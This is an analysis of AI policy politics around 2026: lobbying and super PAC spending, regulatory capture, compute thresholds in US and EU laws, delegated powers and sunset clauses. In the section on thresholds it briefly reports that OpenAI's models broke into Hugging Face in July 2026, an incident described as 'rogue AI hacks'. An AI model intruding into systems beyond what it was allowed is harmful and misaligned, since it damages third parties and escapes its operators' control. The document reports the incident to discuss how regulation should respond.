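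Opponents sometimes make deals as well. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival California ballot proposals on chatbots and children.

### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 86 lobbyists paid by Meta in the spring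 and 111 paid by Google's owner, Alphabet.

Each company reports a single total for all its lobbying, so Meta's figure also includes spending on subjects such as privacy and children's safety. These totals are still small compared with what a rule can cost. Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states would pay for more than 700 years of lobbying at its current rate of about $24 million a year. If a year of lobbying reduced the chance of another such settlement by one percentage point, it would save Meta an average of $170 million.

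Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying again in the second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But parents' groups and small AI safety organisations can't match the largest companies' spending.

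### Money for elections

Most of the election money has gone through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. By September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and politically active nonprofits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Spending on House and Senate races was lower, at $79 million across 68 seats, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

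The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national standard. Its biggest donors include the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

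A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Brad Carson, who made the "meta-law" argument to the Senate, helps to run Public First, so he has an interest in the argument.

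Meta has concentrated on the states, where legislators have passed most of the AI laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both support another for California's legislative races. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections that year.

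These networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies created. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent it against a few prominent critics and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. If this approach frightens other politicians enough, a super PAC seldom has to spend against them. Its ads rarely need to mention the donors' industry. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups mostly ran ads about opposing President Trump and supporting liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026).

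### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Both sides got little for their money. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, and its candidate lost. Leading the Future defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The seat's representative will therefore probably keep voting for stricter AI rules.

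The race could still affect legislators elsewhere. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill now knows that it might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, usually much more than they could spend in reply, but also that Public First might help. No one has yet measured whether fewer legislators sponsor AI bills as a result. The effect would be hard to see because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to write.

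### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

AI groups had spent cautiously before the vote. Both networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. The results in some of the closest races were mixed:

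| Race | AI-linked spending | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from a Leading the Future group and a pro-data-centre group | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from a Public First group | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |
| Florida, 25th House district | About $260,000 from a Leading the Future group | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Won |
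| Florida, 25th House district | About $860,000 from a Public First group | Scott Singer, Republican | Lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | About $590,000 from a Leading the Future group | Aaron Flint, Republican | Conceded |

In South Carolina the spending became an issue when the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Neither network has committed to one party. In Florida's 25th district, the network that wants stricter AI rules supported the Republican, and the network that wants lighter ones supported the Democrat.

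A news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had already won their primaries. Every candidate Public First Action supported had also won, except Bores. These win rates are weak evidence that the spending affected the results, because both networks could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway. If a group supports 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have an even chance, it can expect about 93 wins even if its money changes nothing.

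White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

### What voters were angry about

Many voters had AI in mind, though mostly data centres and electricity bills. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, reports that 56% of voters in exit polls called AI data centres a major factor in their vote for Congress. The same day, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Democratic campaigns and their allies had spent $140 million on advertisements attacking data centres, more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

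Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had voted and spoken in favour of rapid AI development. This does not establish that their positions on AI led to their defeats, because many of the Republicans who kept their seats probably had similar records, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Exit polls may also overstate the influence of data centres, since people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have named data centres as a reason afterwards.

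The same analysis found that the two parties' members of Congress held similar average views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. A voter who rejects a nearby data centre has not expressed a view on incident reports or federal preemption. Public anger about data centres therefore gives little protection against the obscure clauses that, on Freitas-Groff's evidence, are the most likely to last.

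Public opinion of AI as a whole is also negative. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. This makes it riskier for politicians to defend lax rules in public. But, as with Section 230, people can agree that the present situation is bad without agreeing on what should replace it.

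### What the money can and cannot do

The elections are good evidence that money could not make the AI industry popular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the spending had made AI more visible to voters. Companies that hope to keep a favourable rule usually want less attention from voters.

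They are much weaker evidence of influence over legislation. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. Legislators' party and beliefs explained their votes far better than donations did.

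But votes come at the end of the process, and money may matter more before then. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. Each request described the attendees, at random, as either constituents or campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. A company with that sort of access can explain its concerns while staff are still writing a bill, and few voters will learn of any resulting changes.

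Congress has so far passed neither the preemption of state AI laws that Leading the Future's donors want nor the binding federal duties that Public First wants. Preemption has failed despite White House efforts and several attempts in Congress. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most lobbying contests end this way, with neither side getting what it wants. Because federal law is currently lax, the delay helps companies that would rather have no rules, whoever wins elections.

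The Democrats' victory probably won't end the deadlock either. If they lost none of their own Senate seats, seven more would give them about 54, short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster. President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. But the Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. That makes a broad federal ban on state AI laws much less likely, and Ted Cruz will no longer control the committee that has held the bill to repeal Section 230.

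### Whether a stable coalition exists

CSIS found that only modest state bills became law. This is the best evidence for a stable coalition, because those bills were also close to what companies already did. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept that requirement. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added such evaluations to a bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final version.

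After Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in spring 2026, the White House briefly considered making companies submit their most capable models for government review before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

Companies and investors have also spent a great deal on data centres, assuming that the present rules will let them train large models, release them quickly and use copyrighted text, most of it without buying a licence. A strict law would reduce the value of all these investments at once, so even fierce competitors have a common reason to resist it.

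However, modest bills generally pass more easily than strict ones, whoever is lobbying. In 2026 Illinois made outside evaluations compulsory, less than a year after California and New York had rejected that requirement. If a coalition of companies did block it in those two states, the coalition could not stop Illinois from adopting it soon afterwards.

The companies are also divided. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In September, Amodei called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours on one Saturday.

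In November, Amodei proposed binding rules that include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

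Companies risk little by asking for limits while Congress is deadlocked, so their political spending may be a better guide to their intentions. OpenAI is the most confusing case. Its chief executive supports a slower pace, but its president is one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation. The two positions may be less contradictory than they look, because someone could want strict federal duties on advanced models and no state laws.

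The leading developers could form a lasting coalition around a federal law that set moderate duties and prevented states from going further. Anthropic would get binding safety rules, Leading the Future's donors would get one national standard, and all of them would probably defend the law. State officials, child-safety groups and many AI safety groups would then need to change a law that the richest companies in the industry supported. No such agreement existed in December 2026, partly because Public First opposes preemption without adequate federal safeguards and because the November outlines in Congress would let states be stricter.

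The present alliances are therefore too unstable to protect most AI rules, though policy feedback could change this quickly after a law passes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a law or regulator meant to restrain an industry serves the industry instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. American aviation is an example. Between 1938 and 1978, an airline needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission to fly between states, and the board never let a new company join the major national airlines. Congress ended the system in 1978, despite opposition from most of the airlines it protected.

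David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. In October 2025, he had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Outside the White House, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that AI companies might want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors".

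The suspicion is reasonable because a large developer already employs safety researchers, lawyers and security staff, so a law that requires them costs it little extra. The company can therefore appear responsible by proposing what it already does. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI, and the one Anthropic published in 2025 was among the lightest and the only one without security requirements, such as protecting a model from theft.

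Supporters of the plan can reply that its strictest parts would restrict Anthropic first. A start-up with a small model has no training run the government would want to block. The employees who signed the July letter also asked for something that could reduce the value of their own shares. And a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they closed competitors for a day.

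The bill's text is better evidence than anyone's motives:

| Part of the bill | Wording that would protect leading companies | Wording that would restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer, however small or weak its models | Developers of the most capable models |
| Models already on sale | Exempt | Covered |
| Who checks compliance | A body that the leading companies run or pay for | Government staff, or auditors the companies do not choose |
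| Permission for newcomers | Officials may refuse for vague reasons | Officials must approve anyone who passes published tests |
| Lawsuits | Complying with the law gives immunity | Injured people can still sue |
| Competition law | Companies may coordinate on anything they call safety | Companies may coordinate only on named measures, with public records |

Small differences in drafting could decide whether a company supports a rule. Suppose one company is 180 days ahead of its closest rival and the law makes it wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If only the company with the strongest model has to wait, the rival can keep working and cut the lead to about 90 days. If every company must wait when it reaches the same level, the rival later loses 90 days too, and the lead returns to 180. The leading company would have much more reason to want the second version, although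 both would give evaluators the same time to test its model.

AI developers would have to coordinate to slow down together, and competition law can restrict that. A narrow exemption could let them share test results or delay a dangerous training run. A broad one could also let them agree on prices or on which customers to serve, which would give them a financial reason to defend the exemption whether or not it made anyone safer.

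The same checks apply to the light national standard that Leading the Future wants. If it overrode state safety laws and added few duties, the largest developers would gain protection from regulation without having to capture a regulator.

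## Thresholds, delegated powers and expiry dates in AI laws

A law can stay in force for decades after one of its definitions stops covering what lawmakers intended. In AI law, the definition most likely to age this way is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. A duty to publish a safety plan could suit a far more capable model than any that exists today, but it does not apply to a model below the threshold.

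### Where the thresholds are

Developers measure training in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. No known model had reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, but CSIS notes that most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all use the 10²⁶ threshold.

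| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | Models from about 10²³ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Models above 10²⁵, or any the Commission designates | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each such model and report critical safety incidents |
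| California's SB 53, large developers | The same, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with ownership details for large developers and a 72-hour limit for incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Similar, with independent audits for large developers |

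The EU's lower figure comes from Commission guidelines, so the Commission can change it without amending the Act.

### What the thresholds miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on the American threshold in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high.

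Whether a law covers those models depends on which computation it includes. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) or other major change. Anthropic's figure appears to include the same stages. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said it covers the training after the first run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the 2026 Claude models are therefore probably below California's threshold. The EU also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large model's output.

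California's law applies to developers, but most of its duties concern only their largest models. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for its own use and sells another trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The first model makes the company a "frontier developer", so its employees get whistleblower protection, and if its revenue is high enough it must publish a safety framework. But it does not have to publish a report on the model it sells, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving that model. In Europe, both models would be in the upper tier.

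Anthropic is probably a frontier developer. A commenter under backslashN's post guessed that its strongest models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with Kaplan's word "most". The larger gap is that none of the three states' main duties would apply to a company whose best model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable that model was.

In May 2026 CSIS found only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in a list kept by the research group Epoch AI: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The list is incomplete and relies on estimates because leading companies rarely publish their figures. By December, none of the three models above 10²⁶ was among the strongest.

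### How fast a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimates the rate by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them, and attributing the improvement that computation doesn't explain to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years, or about 4.6 × 10²³ after three.

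The rate is uncertain, so the table also shows half and double that figure:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time until the same capability falls below the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 12 times | 5.8 × 10²² | 11 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model now just above the American threshold would fall below the European one in about two years. But small models may benefit less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so a model trained with 4.6 × 10²³ operations might not match today's best.

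If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and one of 4.6 × 10²³ costs about $640,000. A university department could afford the second run, but not the research that made the cheaper method possible.

Governor Newsom gave this kind of gap as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. CSIS quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold.

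### Lowering the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but that would cover companies nobody considers advanced. In October 2026 David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On the assumptions above, a run of that size costs about $14 million, and cheaper chips will reduce that, so Sacks has a point about start-ups. But he also put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that this estimate is far too high for most Claude models.

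Whether a threshold should fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability becomes cheaper to develop, because it remains just as dangerous. If they want early warning of abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold needs to cover only the most advanced models and should move with them. A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long.

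Legislators could base a threshold on the developer's spending instead of the model's. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous year. The bill would cover a cheap model from an expensive research programme and exempt a start-up that could afford only the cheap model. But it would exempt a small company that copied a dangerous method after somebody else had paid to discover it.

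OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would adopt these limits themselves and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than the amount of computation does, because it falls when training methods improve. But it doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks any complete system would have to make up for such drawbacks.

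A limit on loss could also become outdated quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. If a legislator had used the old trend to set a limit that models would reach in three years, models improving at the new rate would have reached it in about five months.

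### An incident outside the definition

Harm thresholds can go wrong, as computation thresholds can. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incident was the sort of warning that iterative deployment is supposed to provide, but SB 53, which had taken effect seven months earlier, did not cover it.

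The response was fast. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Newsom ordered a review in September, and the recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development, and officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to pursue legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

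These are still recommendations, and California's legislature has weakened such ideas before. But they are good evidence against the view that a first AI law will usually be the last. Less visible decisions may be harder to revisit. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports to shape its approach for years. The method for sorting reports may well last longer than the widely debated numerical threshold if Freitas-Groff is right that obscure policies last longest.

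### Who can change a definition

A legislature can reduce the risk of an outdated definition by delegating the power to update it. The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which either can extend to six. Opponents therefore need a majority to block a change, whereas normally its supporters would need one to pass it. The Commission can also move a single model below the threshold into the upper tier, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

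California gave its officials much less power. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has been collecting public comments on all three. But only the legislature can adopt a recommendation, with the governor's signature or by overriding a veto.

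Legislators had considered stronger versions. According to the bill text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the computation threshold from 2027, though the bill's dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists the removal of that power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes excluded models below the computation threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

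Companies had a reasonable argument for this. A developer starting a year-long project wants to know which rules will apply at the end, and an official who can lower a threshold at will can regulate companies that no legislator voted to regulate. The New York law compromises by letting an agency write detailed rules. A federal law that did the same would have to grant that power explicitly, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that changed a threshold without clear permission would probably lose in court.

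Officials don't always use their powers. In 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided that anyone worth $1 million could buy certain risky private investments. It has never raised that figure for inflation, and the share of households that qualify under its wealth and income tests has grown from about 2% to more than 18%.

American export controls on computers are a closer comparison. In 1997 Congress made companies notify the government before shipping computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second to countries such as China and Russia. The law also let the president raise the threshold after a waiting period. Two years later Apple advertised a desktop computer as so fast that the government treated it as a weapon. Presidents raised the threshold several times, and by 2002 it was 190,000 million operations a second, 95 times the original.

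In this case, delegation kept a computing threshold roughly current, which Congress could hardly have done by passing a new statute every year. But every change loosened the rule, as computer companies had wanted. A threshold for AI may need to fall, and the companies it would newly cover will oppose that. The EU's power to raise or lower thresholds is therefore better designed than the power in the July FRONTIER Act, which only allows raising them.

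Legislatures can also refer to outside standards, which experts update. California requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. The EU relies on standards more heavily. A company that follows an official European standard for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. Relying on standards should keep the technical details current, but it also makes the law depend on committees in which industry engineers do much of the work.

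### Europe's digital omnibus

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the committees writing the standards that explained how to comply were late. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that included a delay. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached an agreement in May 2026.

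| Part of the AI Act | Original rule | May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Labels that let software detect AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2026 | From December 2026 |
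| Apps that make sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | Banned |
| Models above 10²⁵ operations | Upper-tier duties | Threshold unchanged |

Companies that make or use high-risk systems gained most, with 12 to 16 more months to comply. Mid-sized companies also got some concessions that the Act had reserved for small ones. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers later change them significantly. Because of the delay, a hiring tool launched in 2027 may therefore never have to comply. Job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protections. The developers of the largest models gained little, since their main duties had already begun in August 2025.

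Europe reopened its main AI law less than two years after it came into force, mostly to loosen it. The negotiations took about six months, while reform of the rules for gene-edited crops took years. One difference is that a start date was approaching, and anyone who blocked a deal would have been responsible for imposing duties that companies could not yet fully understand. Another is that the high-risk duties had not started, so few people had come to depend on them. Similarly, the US Congress repealed a long-term care scheme before it had paid anyone. In the same negotiations, European legislators also tightened the Act where the harm was obvious, adding the ban on sexual images after a scandal over xAI's Grok.

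### What happens when laws expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This seems to be a direct remedy for lock-in, but sunset clauses have a mixed record in the United States.

**The internet tax moratorium.** In October 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Supporters wanted to protect a young industry from a patchwork of state rules while Congress studied the subject, which is much like the reasoning for AI preemption today. Congress kept extending the ban, sometimes for only a few months and in larger spending bills. The ban lapsed for over a year from November 2003, but Congress renewed it retroactively, so a state that had imposed a tax in the meantime would have gained little. In 2016 Congress made the ban permanent in a law mainly about customs and trade. A few states that had taxed internet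 access before 1998 had to stop in 2020.

**The nuclear liability cap.** In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for nuclear accidents for ten years. Congress meant the cap to last only until private insurers had enough experience to take over, but it has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, to run until 2065. The renewals also gave Congress a chance to improve the Act. The government was originally to pay most of the compensation, but from 1975 Congress shifted the cost to reactor owners, who would now contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Occasional lapses put little pressure on the industry, because only new reactors lost coverage.

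The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. A 2004 poll found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, and President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby, which had supported the bill, then opposed it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired that September. A new ban failed in the Senate in 2013, and another passed the House in 2022 but did not become law.

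Congress renewed the two laws that protected an industry and dropped the one that restricted an industry, but sunset clauses do not always favour business. A tax credit for ethanol worth about $6 billion a year expired at the end of 2011 despite a well-organised farm lobby. Congress also repeatedly renewed a temporary part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 that made some states get federal approval before changing their election rules. The Supreme Court disabled it in 2013.

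An expiry date reliably changes which side has to win a vote. Suppose 50 senators want to keep a ban on state AI laws and 50 want to end it. A permanent ban would stay because its opponents would lack the 60 votes needed to repeal it, but a ban with an expiry date would end because its supporters would lack the 60 votes needed to renew it. The assault weapons ban ended because its opponents needed only to prevent a vote in one chamber.

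The internet tax ban survived because it was easy to renew. Few voters wanted a new tax on their internet bills, and party leaders could put an extension into a bill that had to pass. A law is hardest to renew when it has determined opponents who notice its expiry date.

### A three-year preemption

On this record, a three-year ban on state AI laws would be much less dangerous than a permanent one, but it could be extended. It would resemble the internet tax moratorium in its form and main supporters, but its opponents would be stronger. State officials, child-safety groups and a public that thinks AI is moving too fast would have reason to watch the expiry date, and they would need only one chamber or the president on their side to block an extension. Even if the ban expired on time, AI time horizons would have doubled about ten times by then at METR's latest rate.

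Unlike the internet tax moratorium, the June draft of the Great American AI Act sets an expiry date for safety duties as well as for the single national rule. DLA Piper notes that the federal duties to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo audits would expire after three years, while the protection for whistleblowers would not. If Congress did nothing, developers would lose the national rule and safety groups would lose the federal audits. Both would then have a reason to renew the whole package, even if neither liked it much, so a compromise that was meant to be temporary could last.

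States would not recover their powers immediately either. Laws like SB 53 would probably become enforceable again when the ban ended, but the draft would bar states from "continuing in effect" such laws, so somebody might argue in court that states had to pass them again. New laws would take longer. The Texas legislature, for instance, normally meets for 140 days every two years, so if the ban ended in the summer of 2029, Texas might not pass a replacement law until 2031.

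The package's ban on state laws would be easier to extend than its federal duties. Congress could prolong the ban by changing one date in a spending bill, without renewing the duties. The sponsors could make that harder by having the ban end automatically whenever the duties do. A later Congress could still repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.
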